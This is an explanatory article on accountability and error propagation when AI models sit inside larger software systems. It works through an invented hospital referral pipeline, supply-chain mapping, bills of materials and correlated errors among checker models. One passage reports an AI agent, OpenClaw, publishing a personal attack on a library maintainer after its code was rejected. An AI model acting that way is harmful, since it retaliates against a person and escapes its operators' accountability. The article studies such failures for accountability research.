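# Accountability and error propagation when AI models are components of larger software systems

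## AI models as parts of larger systems

An AI model is often one part of a larger software system. Other programs gather its input data or act on its output, and several organisations may each control a piece of the system. When such a system harms someone, it can be hard to find out where the mistake began and who has to answer for it. Engineers study how mistakes pass from one part of a system to the next, which is called error propagation. Accountability, the duty to answer for harm, is studied by philosophers, lawyers and political scientists.

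A component is a part of a software system with defined inputs and outputs, such as a search index, a payment service or an AI model. Its interface is the agreed form of those inputs and outputs. For example, a currency converter takes an amount and two currency codes and returns a number. Data flows from upstream components to downstream ones.

A compound AI system combines one or more models with other components. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. The paper represents such a system as $f(L, C, D)$, where $L$ is the set of large language models (LLMs), $C$ the set of other components and $D$ the design that connects them. Further training alone does not make a model a compound system, because it changes the model without adding other components. Two firms can use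 the same model and database but have very different systems because only one design lets a person see the output before it takes effect.

*LIDL* (2026), a paper on locating defects in software that includes AI models, describes three common designs. In the first, the application just calls the model. In the second, called retrieval-augmented generation, the application first fetches relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. In the third, called an agent, the application lets the model work through several steps and use tools.

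### An invented hospital

Here is an invented example, with invented figures. A hospital receives 10,000 referral letters a month, in which doctors ask for a patient to see a specialist. Software sorts the letters in four steps:

1. A reader model extracts the facts from the letter. It gets them right in 98% of cases.
2. A retriever, which is a search component, looks for the clinical guideline that applies. It finds the right one in 95% of cases.
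3. A general-purpose model takes the facts and the guideline and assigns an urgency. It assigns the right one in 97% of cases when its inputs are right.
4. A scheduler, which is ordinary code, books the appointment.

A nurse can review the booking.

The model provider develops the general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The integrator builds it into the referral product. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The nurse works for the hospital. The patient waits too long if a letter about a suspected tumour is marked routine.

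### How a learned component differs from ordinary code

A programmer wrote the scheduler's rules, whereas developers trained the general-purpose model on examples because nobody could state the rule it needed to follow. This difference would not show on a diagram, where both would be boxes with arrows in and out.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses tax software to show how faults can be located and repaired. One component computes income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the tax return. For any input, each output is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income component is at fault and is the one to repair. The repair never makes the overall system less correct, though it may expose a bug elsewhere that the original bug had hidden.

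In 2017, Nushi and colleagues analyzed an image-captioning system made of three models. One detected objects in a picture, another wrote 500 candidate sentences about them, and a third chose the caption. For one picture it chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, and the sentence writer had used it in an odd sentence that it ranked only 108th, but the ranker still chose that sentence. Each component performed somewhat poorly, but none poorly enough to be clearly responsible for the error. When the researchers corrected the detector's output by hand for another picture, the caption got worse because it now mentioned a person who was not there. That system is now outdated, but errors in any chain of learned components can be similarly hard to trace and fix.

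The tax example makes ordinary software look more precisely specified than it usually is. Kästner and colleagues concede that working programmers almost never have complete formal specifications, and that ordinary components clash too. For example, call forwarding and call waiting, developed separately, can both respond to the same call on a busy line. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is large. Tax software that returns a wrong figure for even one valid input has a bug that somebody should fix, whereas a model with 97% accuracy, like the hospital's, is expected to get some letters wrong.

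*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things a specification can contain: a statement of the task and a way to check whether a given answer fulfils it. For example, "Assign the right urgency to this referral" is a vague statement of a task. Checking the answer requires a clinician, and two clinicians may disagree.

Developers usually state the task in a prompt, a written instruction to the model, and prompts leave out many requirements. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, then checked the outputs against both the stated and unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that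 apply only under some condition, such as a warning about bad weather, the share was 22.9%. This lower share matters for a hospital because many of its rules are conditional.

When a new version of a model replaced an old one, large drops in performance were also almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because performance could fall by 19% as requirements were added. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones were better at meeting unstated requirements, so these percentages have probably improved since, but developers still cannot test for requirements they haven't thought of.

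The same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes an ordinary processing step as $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$, where the same state $s_k$ and input $x_k$ lead to the same next state. Language models can break this rule even under settings that should enforce it. The causes include small numerical effects and the way servers batch incoming requests, which changes from moment to moment. In principle, a system could classify the same referral letter as urgent on Monday and routine on Tuesday.

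Mandl and colleagues care less about identical wording than about differences that carry over into later steps, which seems right. If two summaries of a letter lead to the same booking, the difference between them doesn't matter to the hospital. Perfect repeatability also wouldn't make the model correct, because the model would still get the same letters wrong every time.

Models are still useful in such systems because ordinary code is bad at reading free text. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) assigns looping, branching and error handling to code because they have to run exactly as specified. It assigns tasks such as summarising a letter or judging its urgency to a model because they have no fully specified correct output. When something goes wrong, the cause can be hard to identify. An AI engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) said that in traditional software it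 is clear that "line 300 in a specific file caused the problem", but that with a probabilistic system it is difficult to blame anyone.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Blaming someone can mean several things, which people often fail to distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how people frequently confuse responsibility with liability in particular.

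Moral responsibility here means blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argues that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without blame. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for certain kinds of accident even if nobody shows that it did anything wrong.

Accountability is an arrangement between an actor and what the political scientist Mark Bovens calls a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use this definition to set out what any real arrangement must specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

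Suppose the hypothetical hospital's software marks that letter about a suspected tumour as routine. An engineer at the integrator who had ignored a failed test would bear moral responsibility, even if nobody asked her about it. The hospital's director might have to explain the delay to a regulator without having touched the software. Even if everyone had acted with care, the law could still require the integrator to compensate the patient.

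### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, so that people were harmed and nobody answered for it. She attributed this to four barriers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied the list to machine learning and found that all four barriers still existed, most of them more strongly than before.

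The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that none of them is clearly to blame. Nissenbaum found this problem at several levels at once: no one person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the underlying hardware may also be faulty. Machine learning involves more people, including those who frame the problem and choose the data, those who train and compare models, and those who monitor the chosen model in use. Any of them may start from another company's general-purpose model, which many people also helped build. If that model then does badly at a specific job, part of the fault may lie with a developer who never stated its limits and part with a user who never checked them. Even people within this chain of contributors may not know who is at fault, because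 each can see only so far along it, a limit that researchers call the accountability horizon.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) raises the concern that training merges much of the judgment of many people into a single set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In most institutions, several people handle a serious decision, and one of them may catch another's mistake. With a trained model, a skewed guideline for the people who rated its training examples can affect every deployment at once, unless something downstream catches the flaw.

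Nissenbaum objected that programmers spoke of bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody was responsible. In 1996 this was often an excuse. Cooper and colleagues admit that it is harder to dismiss now, because some error is inherent in a statistical method. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can reply that they always expected some misses. If accuracy later drops well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug, when the real cause may be negligence or a change in the data. Similarly, the integrator in the hospital example could answer every complaint about a missorted letter by citing the 97% figure. The answer would be true, but it wouldn't settle whether 97% was good enough or who decided that it was.

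Blaming a computer for a failure hides the fact that people made the decisions behind it. Nissenbaum compared a computer to a bullet, which plays a part in causing harm but has no intentions and cannot carry blame. An engineering manager in the interviews that Nguyen and colleagues analysed also saw a problem with blaming the system, saying that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Cooper and colleagues found newer ways of shifting blame to the computer. Developers attribute a failure to the randomness in training, or treat a guaranteed error rate as a fixed property of the system when it results from people's choices. They can also call a single error a bug and then, if nobody accepts that, say that the model is performing within its expected error. Humanlike systems probably make it easier to shift blame in these ways because, as *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns, they encourage users to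 treat them as accountable persons.

Ownership without liability is the most direct of the barriers. Software companies claim ownership of a product but disclaim responsibility for what it does, usually in the licence terms. Cooper and colleagues describe suppliers that cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine a system, and manufacturers that blame the user, as Tesla did after accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. In the hospital, the manufacturer would most likely blame the nurse. A disclaimer can also cover many parties. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that Nguyen and colleagues examined, depends on framework developers, model providers, plugin authors and the people who run it, and its licence disclaims liability for all of them.

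Cooper and colleagues think people can weaken these barriers, and their best evidence is the history of algorithmic discrimination. Many researchers developed training methods to correct unfair outputs, rather than dismissing them as a bug or an unavoidable result of biased data. Cooper and colleagues also propose standards of care for reusing models, audits at each stage of development, and strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

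Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that some arrangements have a built-in "responsibility gap", the philosophers' term for cases where nobody could be accountable, however hard people try. In their main example, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of a well-known software library after the agent's proposed code was rejected, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. They also fault earlier work for treating the barriers to accountability separately, when one can worsen another. A long supply chain, for example, makes a system harder to understand, which makes it easier to shift blame.

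Their evidence is 15 papers, 27 interviews and this one case, which is enough to make the idea plausible but not to show how common such arrangements are. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because Nguyen and colleagues mean that effort fails while the arrangement stays the same, and they allow that changing it may make accountability possible. The invented hospital is a much easier case than OpenClaw because the model provider, the integrator and the hospital are all organisations that a regulator can find and question, although the regulator would not know at first which of them controlled the part that failed.

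## Mapping the components and who controls them

Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can work out who controls each part of a system by keeping an inventory, a table with one row for each component. The deployer is usually best placed to keep it because the deployer sees the whole workflow in use, but will need the integrator's help to fill in the table.

### Making the inventory

The easiest way to start is to follow one real case through the system, such as a single referral letter, and write down every program that reads it or acts on it. It is worth repeating this with a few unusual cases because they may take a different route. A handwritten letter, for example, might go to a separate transcription service that typed letters never reach. The inventory then records six things:

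1. what each component is, including any store of data that other components search
2. who supplies it, and which version is running
3. what data it receives and sends
4. what it may change, such as a patient's record or an appointment
5. who can alter it, including anyone who can edit its prompt, settings or data
6. who depends on it without appearing in any record

The last of these is the hardest to find out. A program's output often ends up in a file or database that other people can read, and they may start to rely on it without telling anyone. Access logs show which accounts read the output, and the hospital can ask the owners of those accounts what they use it for.

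Here is the inventory for the invented hospital, with further invented details. It has five rows for a four-step workflow because the guideline library that the retriever searches is also a component.

| Component | Supplier and version | Data in and out | What it may change | Who can alter it | Unrecorded dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Integrator, 3.1 | Letter in, facts out | Nothing outside the workflow | Integrator | An analyst who copies the facts into a monthly report |
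| Retriever | Integrator, 2.4 | Facts in, guideline out | Nothing outside the workflow | Integrator | None found |
| Guideline library | Hospital, 12th edition | Search in, guideline text out | Nothing outside the workflow | Hospital's clinical staff | A training course that links to it |
| General-purpose model | Model provider, exact version unknown | Facts and guideline in, urgency out | Nothing directly, but the scheduler acts on its output | Model provider (the model), integrator (the prompt) | A manager who plans staffing from the number of urgent letters |
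| Scheduler | Integrator, 5.0 | Urgency in, booking out | The appointment calendar | Integrator (the code), hospital's IT staff (the settings) | A patient transport service that reads the bookings each night |

The table shows that all three organisations can affect how urgent a letter appears. The model provider can update the model, the integrator can rewrite the prompt, and the hospital can replace a guideline. If a letter about a suspected tumour is marked routine, an investigator would want to know whether any of them had recently made such a change. The table also shows who else a change could hurt. For example, the integrator could make the model stricter about what counts as urgent without knowing that the manager exists, and her staffing plan would then go wrong.

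### Why the inventory stays incomplete

The hospital's suppliers have suppliers of their own, which makes a complete map hard to draw, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Several firms share the work of producing, deploying and using a system, and each depends on the others' work, often without knowing who they are. For example, universities bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service, so a university listing its suppliers could easily have left Amazon out.

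The same firm can also appear in several places in the chain. In a typical chain that Cobbe and colleagues describe, one cloud company hosts an AI service, supplies a different AI service to another firm, and hosts the finished application. The hospital's table lists the integrator and the model provider as separate suppliers, but both might rent computers from the same company, so one outage could stop them both.

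Data can take a different route from one request to the next. For example, a video service that detects a face might send the picture to a second firm to identify the person, and the result might trigger an alert at a third. If the service detects no face, neither of the other firms is involved. The full set of participants may therefore be clear only after the system has produced its output. Relationships between pairs of firms tend to last longer, so an inventory can still list the regular suppliers accurately.

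Cobbe and colleagues put the accountability horizon, the limit of what a firm can see along the chain, at about one or two steps. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but often knows nothing about the rest. The limit applies in both directions, so the model provider may not know that a hospital uses its model to sort letters about suspected tumours, and the hospital may not know how the provider trained or tested the model.

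Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe the same limit using a graph in which arrows run from each model or dataset to whatever developers make from it. If a developer can see only $m$ steps back, anything that happens between components further back is a "hidden interaction". Suppose the integrator fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on data it buys from another company. Unknown to the integrator, that company took many of its examples from the dataset used to train the original model. The new model may be overconfident about cases like those, and the integrator would have no reason to check.

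Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment, on which many AI laws rely, is arguably the wrong tool for such chains. It requires knowing how a model was made and how people use it, and often no single firm knows both. This conclusion seems too strong for the hospital, where three organisations could agree by contract to share what they know. The conclusion fits better when a small developer signs up online for a service on standard terms it cannot negotiate.

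To extend the horizon, providers could ask customers what they plan to do with a service, as banks do. Firms could also track data as it passes between them, and laws could require firms to disclose their arrangements. Cobbe and colleagues admit that checks on customers reveal only another step or two. They also argue from examples, which cannot show how far firms typically see.

### A map of the industry

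In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the chain from public information. They began with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each month since November 2022, they ran Google searches for news of each provider's partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract relationships between pairs of organisations from the pages.

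By the end of October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents, which mentioned about 9,700 organisations and other actors. They removed actors that appeared fewer than three times, along with unclear or irrelevant relationships, and merged repeated reports of the same relationship within a month. This left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. To check the results, they compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. Forty-five were fully correct, and one listed an established deal as proposed. They couldn't check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

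The network looks highly concentrated. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 80% of the links. Cen and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, $H = \sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is company $i$'s share of the links. Its reciprocal, $1/H$, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. This number was about 28 for links concerning AI models, which 1,204 companies had, and about 18 for links concerning computing hardware, which 740 companies had.

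Some of this concentration probably comes from the method. A search that starts from 36 model providers will mostly find links near those 36, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. The method also counts a relationship again each time journalists write about it. But it ignores the size of each link, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. The figures are a reasonable guide to which companies are central, but weaker evidence of how much of the market they control.

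An organisation making its own inventory will find the map most useful for identifying its suppliers' suppliers. According to one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. A company that bought such an application might list IBM and never learn that some of its requests went to OpenAI. But the map covers organisations rather than the components of a particular product, and it leaves out private deals. It might also omit a small firm like the hospital's integrator.

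### How explanations lose accuracy between firms

Even with a complete map, a patient wouldn't know why the software marked her letter as routine. Somebody would have to explain the decision, but each firm can examine only its own part of the system. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when the last firm in a chain builds its explanation from those its suppliers give it. In their example, a developer has to tell applicants why its hiring tool, which uses other firms' software to process applications, rejected them.

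An explanation here is an estimate of how much a model's output would change if its inputs changed slightly. For a model $g$ and an input $z$, it is the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_u \lVert g(z+\delta u) - g(z) - W^\top u \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a small random change and $\delta$ controls its size. In other words, $W$ is the best straight-line approximation to the model near that input. Each firm estimates $W$ for its own model by querying it many times. The last firm then combines the estimates with the chain rule from calculus, which involves multiplying them together.

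Every estimate contains some error, and multiplication can make the errors grow. For a chain of $d$ models in a line, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

$$a^{d-1}e_d + b\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} a^{\tau-1}.$$

Here $e_d$ is the error in explaining the model furthest upstream, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the models and on how accurate the firms' estimates are. If $a$ were 2, a chain of four models could multiply the original error by eight, and the second term would add more. The error grows exponentially only if $a$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that each firm's errors are random and unrelated to what happens upstream.

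Hopkins and colleagues then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing the combined explanations with ones calculated from the whole chain at once. As chains got longer, or as each model drew on more suppliers, the two kinds of explanation pointed in increasingly different directions. Applicants who followed the combined explanation also consistently had to change more to reverse a rejection, so relying on it would take more effort than necessary.

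The simulations don't show how quickly explanations get worse in real products, but they suggest a remedy. Anyone who can run the whole chain can test it directly, without relying on the suppliers' accounts. The hospital could change one detail of the patient's letter, run it through the software several times, and see whether the urgency changed. Hopkins and colleagues assume that firms will usually avoid this because a full explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. For a single disputed letter about a suspected tumour, running that many seems worthwhile.

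### How a base model limits the products built on it

Hopkins and colleagues also studied how a developer's choices affect firms that later fine-tune its model. They used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models were supposed to identify the type of bird without relying on the background, which was correlated with the right answer. The background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

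The researchers trained base models to minimise $\text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{unfairness}$, where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on fairness. They tried three definitions of fairness, one of which requires a model to give each answer equally often for both backgrounds. They then fine-tuned the base models with separate fairness penalties, and trained over 10,000 models in total.

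When the fairness penalty on the base model was stronger, the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness after fine-tuning was worse. This trade-off also depended more on the definition of fairness used for the base model than on the one used in fine-tuning. In a simplified mathematical model, Hopkins and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo the base developer's constraint, but doing so makes the fine-tuner's other aims harder to meet.

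Hopkins and colleagues chose fairness only as an example, so this is not an argument against making base models fair. They believe that other design choices, including the decision to ignore an issue, have similar effects. They tested only small image classifiers, so their result suggests a risk for large general-purpose models but doesn't establish it. If the hospital's model provider had trained its model to avoid alarming people, the integrator might be able to override this tendency only by making the model's judgments of urgency worse in other ways. The integrator would want to know about such choices before building the product.

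### Bills of materials for AI

A supplier can pass on some of this information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a piece of software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published the latest general guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. They ask for each component's name, producer, version, licence and dependencies, as well as a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

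Large organisations use too much software to check by hand, so these lists need to be machine-readable. The two widely used formats are SPDX, an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, an Ecma International standard. CISA and its partners also want whoever writes the list to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld. This helps with the accountability horizon because it shows whether a supplier cannot see the information or will not reveal it.

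That guidance applies to AI systems but contains nothing specific to them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a separate list of 50 elements for AI. They cover the bill of materials itself, the overall system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, its security, and its performance. For example, a supplier would describe how data flows between components and give each model's known limitations, the earlier models it came from, and the sources of its training data. The elements are voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that they could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act.

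These elements would fill the first three columns of the hospital's table. None specifically covers what a component may change, who can alter it, or who depends on it unofficially. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but decided against it.

Models that run on their provider's servers are harder to document. The integrator in the hospital example has no copy of the general-purpose model, so it cannot calculate its hash and would have to enter "unknown". It must trust the provider about which version is running, and providers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

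Even a complete bill of materials reveals little about how a model behaves. With ordinary software, if researchers find a flaw in a library that is not on the list, the flaw should not affect the software. The list can't rule out a model's mistakes in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell from a finished model what each model or dataset contributed to it. The 50 elements also don't cover the prompt, so two products with identical entries could sort the same letter differently.

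The performance elements cover security and operations, such as how often the system is available, but not accuracy at the task. A supplier could link to its own test results, but these would usually describe the model by itself. The invented hospital's 97% applies to this workflow, and somebody would have to measure it on the hospital's own letters.

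## Estimating how errors travel between components

An inventory shows which components depend on each other, but not how often the whole system is wrong. The simplest way to estimate that is to multiply the components' accuracies together. In the invented hospital, the reader model, the retriever and the general-purpose model can each make mistakes, so the share of letters with the right urgency is

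$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 = 0.903.$$

With 10,000 letters a month, about 970 get the wrong urgency, before the nurse catches any. That is more than three times the 300 errors expected from the general-purpose model's 3% error rate alone. Longer chains are less accurate still, and ten components in a row, each 97% accurate, would get only 74% of cases right.

The 970 includes errors in both directions. A letter marked not urgent enough delays that patient's care, while one marked too urgent takes an urgent appointment that someone else needed. The hospital would want to count the two separately because they do different amounts of harm.

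The multiplication also assumes that a bad input always leads to a wrong urgency, that the reader and the retriever make errors independently, and that data only flows forwards. Real systems usually break all three assumptions, which can make the estimate too high or far too low.

### Recovering from a bad input

The general-purpose model might recognise a suspected tumour as urgent even with the wrong guideline in front of it. With only a few levels of urgency to choose from, it will also sometimes be right by luck. Suppose it is right in 40% of cases with a bad input. Both inputs are right in 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of cases, so the overall accuracy is

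$$0.931 \times 0.97 + 0.069 \times 0.40 = 0.931.$$

(It is a coincidence that 0.931 appears twice.) About 690 letters a month now get the wrong urgency, rather than 970.

The 40% is hard to measure because bad inputs are rare. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain only about 69 bad inputs. If the model got 40% of those right, the true figure could plausibly be from 28% to 52%, or between 610 and 770 letters given the wrong urgency each month. The hospital could narrow this range by deliberately corrupting some inputs, although planted errors may be easier or harder to recover from than natural ones.

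How often the general-purpose model recovers from a bad input also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Raising the retriever's accuracy from 95% to 97% would prevent about 190 wrong urgencies a month if the model never recovered, but only about 110 if it recovered 40% of the time.

### Correlated errors

A badly written letter might cause errors in both the reader and the retriever. If the retriever failed on every letter that the reader got wrong, both inputs would be right in 95% of cases, and the original estimate of 970 would fall to about 785. If the two never failed on the same letter, the estimate would rise slightly, to about 980. Correlated errors therefore don't increase the total in a chain, because the mistakes fall on fewer letters.

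Correlated errors do a lot of harm when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two models check the urgencies and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% of the wrong urgencies. But if the second checker misses 70% of what the first one missed, that rises to 14%. Of the hospital's 690 wrong urgencies, about 97 would get past both checkers instead of 28.

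Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If two checkers miss errors at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate at which both miss the same error is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. In the example this is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$, so a joint rate of 14% means a correlation of 0.625. The joint rate can never exceed the miss rate of the better checker. Here the worst case is 20%, when the second checker adds nothing.

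Errors are strongly correlated across language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that pairs often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects them. A hospital that bought one to check the other could not have seen this overlap in an inventory of its software.

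Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

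Using checkers from different developers is an obvious remedy, but in one test it reduced shared errors only slightly with one type of probe and not at all with another. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models in five families, judge the same statements. They read the judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With the first type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

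The formula's first term depends only on how accurate the models are, and it accounted for about half of the shared errors. A checker's accuracy therefore usually matters more than whether it comes from a different brand. Between checkers of similar accuracy, the one whose errors are less correlated with those of the model it checks is still the better choice.

Adding more checkers helps less than people might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli then calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

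$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would almost always have been right if the judges had erred independently. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people also disagreed about, so some of the errors are debatable. But the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on the other tasks too, including one where it was right more than 90% of the time.

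Correlations between pairs of components also don't determine how often all of them fail at once. If three checkers each miss half of all errors, and no two of them are correlated, all three could miss the same error 25% of the time, or never, depending on how their misses line up. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that votes or chooses among the models' answers, because no such method can succeed when all of the answers are wrong.

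Measuring shared errors normally requires the right answers, which a hospital may not have for most of its letters. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. The hospital could ask both checkers about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "this patient should be seen within two weeks" and "this patient can wait longer than two weeks". If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. The method gives only a minimum, because it misses every case where both checkers confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. For the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

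### Feedback loops

Many systems send their outputs back in as inputs. Suppose the hospital's software saves each urgency in the patient's record, and the reader model picks it up when another letter about the same patient arrives. Suppose also that every 100 wrong urgencies in one month cause 20 more in the next. If $e_t$ is the number of wrong urgencies in month $t$, then

$$e_{t+1} = 690 + 0.2\,e_t.$$

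The number of errors rises from 690 to 828 to 856 and settles at 690 / (1 − 0.2), or about 860. If every 100 errors caused 50 more, the number would settle at 1,380. If every 100 caused 100 or more, it would keep growing until nearly every letter was wrong.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) use an equation of the same form for errors that pass along a chain of models. They point out that errors remain even in a stable loop as long as new ones keep arriving. The hospital could therefore reduce the total either by making fewer new errors or by weakening the loop, for instance by keeping old urgencies out of the reader's input.

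A loop can also make the hospital's measurements unreliable. If staff judged new urgency ratings by comparing them with earlier ones in the record, they would mistake a repeated error for consistency.

### Predicting the spread from local measurements

The calculations so far treat each output as right or wrong, but a component can also distort its input slightly, and the next component can reduce or increase that distortion. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a model for predicting the combined effect. Here an agent is a language model with an assigned role that reads other agents' messages and writes its own.

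The method starts by running a task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, keeping everything else the same. The normal run doesn't have to be correct, because the aim is to see what the planted error changes. A separate language model, the observer, then compares the two runs. It scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, for each of four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations (made-up content), departures from the source material, and irrelevance.

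Next, the researchers fit two sets of numbers for each agent $v$:

$$\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}} \approx A_v\mathbf{f}_v, \qquad \mathbf{x}_v^{\text{out}} \approx M_v\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}_v$ lists the planted change, if it reaches this agent directly, and the changes in upstream agents' outputs. The input assembly matrix $A_v$ describes how those changes combine into a change in what the agent reads. The response matrix $M_v$ describes how that change affects what the agent writes. Keeping the two matrices separate helps distinguish an agent that handles errors badly from one that receives many of them.

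Finally, the researchers connect the agents' equations in the order the agents run. They measure the change at the point where the error enters, predict the first agent's output, use that to work out the next agent's input, and continue to the end. If agents exchange messages over several rounds, each round counts as a separate step, so the calculation still moves forwards.

A simplified version uses one number for each component, its gain. Suppose the hospital's reader has a gain of 0.8, its retriever 1.1 and its general-purpose model 0.5. The reader passes on 80% of a disturbance, the retriever makes it 10% larger, and the general-purpose model halves it. The whole chain passes on

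$$0.8 \times 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.44$$

of the original disturbance. But the general-purpose model also receives the facts directly from the reader. If its gain is 0.5 for those too, this shorter route adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, for a total of 0.84. A diagram that left out the direct connection would miss almost half of the effect.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three sizes of the open model Qwen in six kinds of workflow, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a network in which agents exchange messages. The main test used questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers fitted REPA on one set of questions and tested it on others. They then ranked the test conditions by the predicted change in the final output and compared that with the ranking by actual change. The average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression,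 which predicts the final change from the planted one without accounting for the agents in between.

REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error between 0.22 and 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. It therefore seems better suited to finding the most fragile workflow than to estimating how much an error will distort the result. Across ten question sets on different subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

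The measurements also depend on the observer model. Yu and colleagues compared it with two stronger models and found that it agreed with them well on factual mistakes but less well on hallucinations. The check didn't cover the earlier scoring procedure used for the main predictions.

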